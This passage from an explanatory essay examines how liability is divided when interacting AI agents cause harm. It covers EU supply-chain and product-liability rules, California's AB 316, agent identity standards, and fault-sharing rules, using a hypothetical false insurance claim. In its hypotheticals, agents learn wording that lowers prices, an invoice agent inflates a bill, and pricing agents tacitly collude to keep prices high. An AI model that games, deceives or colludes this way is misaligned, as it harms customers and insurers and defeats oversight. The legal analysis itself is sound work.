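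The supply-chain duties would help the health insurer get information from its suppliers. It must have a written agreement with each firm whose AI system, model, tool, service or component it builds into the high-risk system. The agreement specifies the information, technical access and other help the insurer needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendment introduced fines for violating this duty. But firms that publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the product is a general-purpose AI model.

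When one firm turns another's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

These duties don't extend to every firm whose agents affect the network. If a hospital's agent sends medical records to the health insurer, the hospital probably doesn't need to sign a supply-chain agreement, because it supplies information rather than a component. This holds even if its agent has learned which wording leads to lower prices. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act. The Act fits a network that one firm assembles from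 other firms' parts much better than a network of independent firms.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defects in their products, including software, without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products used with it, including connected products. An agent that works well alone may therefore still be defective.

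The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. When several manufacturers are liable for the same damage, the claimant can seek the full amount from any of them.

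None of this would help the insurer recover the money it paid for a bumper that nobody replaced, because the directive protects people, not companies, and doesn't cover purely financial losses. It covers injury, damage to private property, and loss of private data. The result might be different if a repair-planning agent chose the wrong brake part and a driver was injured, because the driver could use the rules on disclosure and presumptions against the agent's manufacturer.

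### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which has applied since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the bumper case, the repair firm, the insurer and the suppliers would all lose this defence. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan objects that the statute doesn't specify which company loses the defence when systems from three companies interact, but the wording covers all three.

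The more serious gap is that AB 316 doesn't divide responsibility among these firms. It bars them from blaming the software, but each can still dispute causation or argue that another party was at fault.

### Singapore's framework and NIST's standards work

In January 2026 Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Srinivasan describes as the first government framework for such systems. It is guidance, so it doesn't give an injured person a right to compensation or records. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report draws two controls from it. An organisation should give each agent its own identity in the system that manages staff access, instead of letting it use an employee's login. Firms that share an environment should also map what data passes between them. A court might use such guidance to judge whether a firm took reasonable care.

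NIST, the US standards agency, announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to Srinivasan, agent identity is one of the initiative's main research priorities, and a concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to networks of agents. Such standards could link a logged action to the firm whose agent took it, but they wouldn't require anyone to keep logs.

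Standards also need an institution that issues trusted credentials. Let's Encrypt automatically issues free certificates for secure websites, which helped make secure connections nearly universal. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources report finds no equivalent for agents. Credentials are also hard to withdraw, because without a central authority there is no reliable way to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Current systems therefore issue credentials that expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

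### Liability for one wrongful payment

Suppose again that the insurer pays $3,000 for the bumper that nobody replaced. Its simplest remedy is to demand the money back from the repair firm by showing that the firm didn't do the work. The insurer doesn't need a theory of shared responsibility for this, or to find out why its own agents approved the claim.

The driver might lose money too. If her policy covers $5,000 of repairs a year, the false claim leaves only $2,000. If she later has an accident that costs $5,000 to repair, the insurer will refuse to pay the other $3,000. She could probably sue the insurer under her policy, since a payment for work that nobody did shouldn't reduce her cover.

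Dividing liability matters more if the contract doesn't settle the matter and the driver has to prove fault. Suppose a court with complete records would assign 60% of the fault to the repair firm, 30% to the insurer for removing the human check, and 10% to a supplier that hid a known weakness in its checking agent. Srinivasan names three rules that lawmakers could adopt but doesn't choose between them:

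- Under *joint and several liability*, the driver can collect the full amount from any responsible firm, which can then seek contributions from the others.
- Under *proportional fault*, each firm owes the driver only its own share.
- Under a *rebuttable presumption*, the firm behind the agent that coordinated the work bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise.

The table shows how the rules would work in a simplified version of the case. In the last row, the insurer counts as the coordinating firm and fails to rebut the presumption.

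| Rule | What the driver can collect | If the repair firm is bankrupt | What she must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $3,000 from any of the three | $3,000 | That the firm she sues was at fault and contributed to the loss |
| Proportional fault | $1,800, $900 and $300 | $1,200 | Fault and causation for each firm, so that the court can set shares |
| Presumption against the coordinating firm | $3,000 from the insurer | $3,000 | Which firm's agent coordinated the work |

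Proportional fault looks fairest to the firms, but it depends most on records. It may also reward bad record-keeping, because a firm might end up with a smaller share of the liability than it deserves if nobody can reconstruct its part.

Joint and several liability protects the driver better, but it can leave one firm paying another's share. If the insurer paid her $3,000 and the repair firm was bankrupt, the insurer could recover only the supplier's $300 and would bear $2,700, unless the law spread the missing share among the remaining firms. The supplier might have to pay the full $3,000 despite being only 10% at fault. A small firm might refuse to join a network on those terms. It might instead demand to see its partners' test results first, which could be a good outcome.

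Presuming that the coordinating firm is responsible gives it a strong reason to keep records, because it would need them to prove that somebody else was responsible. This presumption works well when one agent divides a task among the others. In the claims network, it is unclear which agent coordinates, because the repair firm's agent starts the process, three agents vote, and the payment agent only counts the votes.

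Srinivasan's version of the presumption applies to the coordinating agent's developer. If the insurer had bought its payment agent, the presumption would fall on a supplier that didn't choose the voting rule or remove the human check. Applying the presumption to the operator that connected the agents would make more sense. That could still cause a problem if the insurer was the claimant, because it would have to disprove its own responsibility before it could recover anything from a supplier.

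The rules can also be combined. The driver could collect the full amount from the insurer, and the firms could then divide the bill by fault or by a formula in their contracts. This would leave the firms, which have most of the evidence, to settle any dispute over their shares.

### Whether existing liability is enough

The deflationary reply to responsibility gaps has a legal counterpart, which holds that existing liability rules are enough because every agent has a firm that built, bought or used it and can be sued. The bumper case gives this view considerable support, because the driver can sue the insurer, and the insurer can sue the repair firm, without either having to work out how the agents influenced one another.

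Srinivasan accepts that people can't escape responsibility by pointing to an AI's autonomy, but argues that this principle isn't enough. Without a record of what passed between agents at each handoff, a claimant finds it nearly impossible to prove which agent caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing fault.

This argument is strongest when agents choose their partners while they work. Suppose the repair firm's agent finds an invoice-writing agent in a public directory, and that agent inflates the bill. No person chose this combination, and the repair firm may not know that the second agent took part. US law on component parts assumes that a manufacturer selected the parts in advance, so it is unclear who counts as the assembler. But the insurer could probably still recover its money from the repair firm, because the firm submitted the invoice. It would be harder for the repair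 firm to find the invoice-writing agent's developer and prove what the agent did.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different claimants in mind. A customer with an insurance policy, or anyone else who is owed a result, may not need to prove what happened inside the network. That proof is usually necessary for a claimant who must show fault and causation, and for a firm that wants its partners to contribute.

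For these claimants, the firm with the legal duty may not have the evidence. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but not which version of the model ran, how it was prompted, which documents it looked up or which thresholds it applied. The insurer might be able to prove that a supplier's agent approved the claim but not which version did.

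Courts can often order a firm to hand over its existing records, but they can't recover records that nobody made. Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a log entry for every handoff between agents, stating which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Logging every handoff, including trivial ones within a single company, could be expensive and intrusive. A narrower rule could cover handoffs that occur between firms and lead to a payment or another decision about a person. If a firm failed to keep the required record, the court could presume that its agent had contributed to the loss. This would extend the approach of the Product Liability Directive to financial losses.

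Even complete records might not help when no firm has clearly done anything wrong. Suppose the repair firms' agents learn to keep prices high without contacting one another, and drivers across the country pay higher premiums. Every invoice is for real work, and the logs show each agent responding sensibly to the prices it could see. Competition law usually requires evidence that firms agreed or otherwise coordinated, and the logs might not contain any. Drivers might then have no claim against any of the firms, even if they could identify them all.
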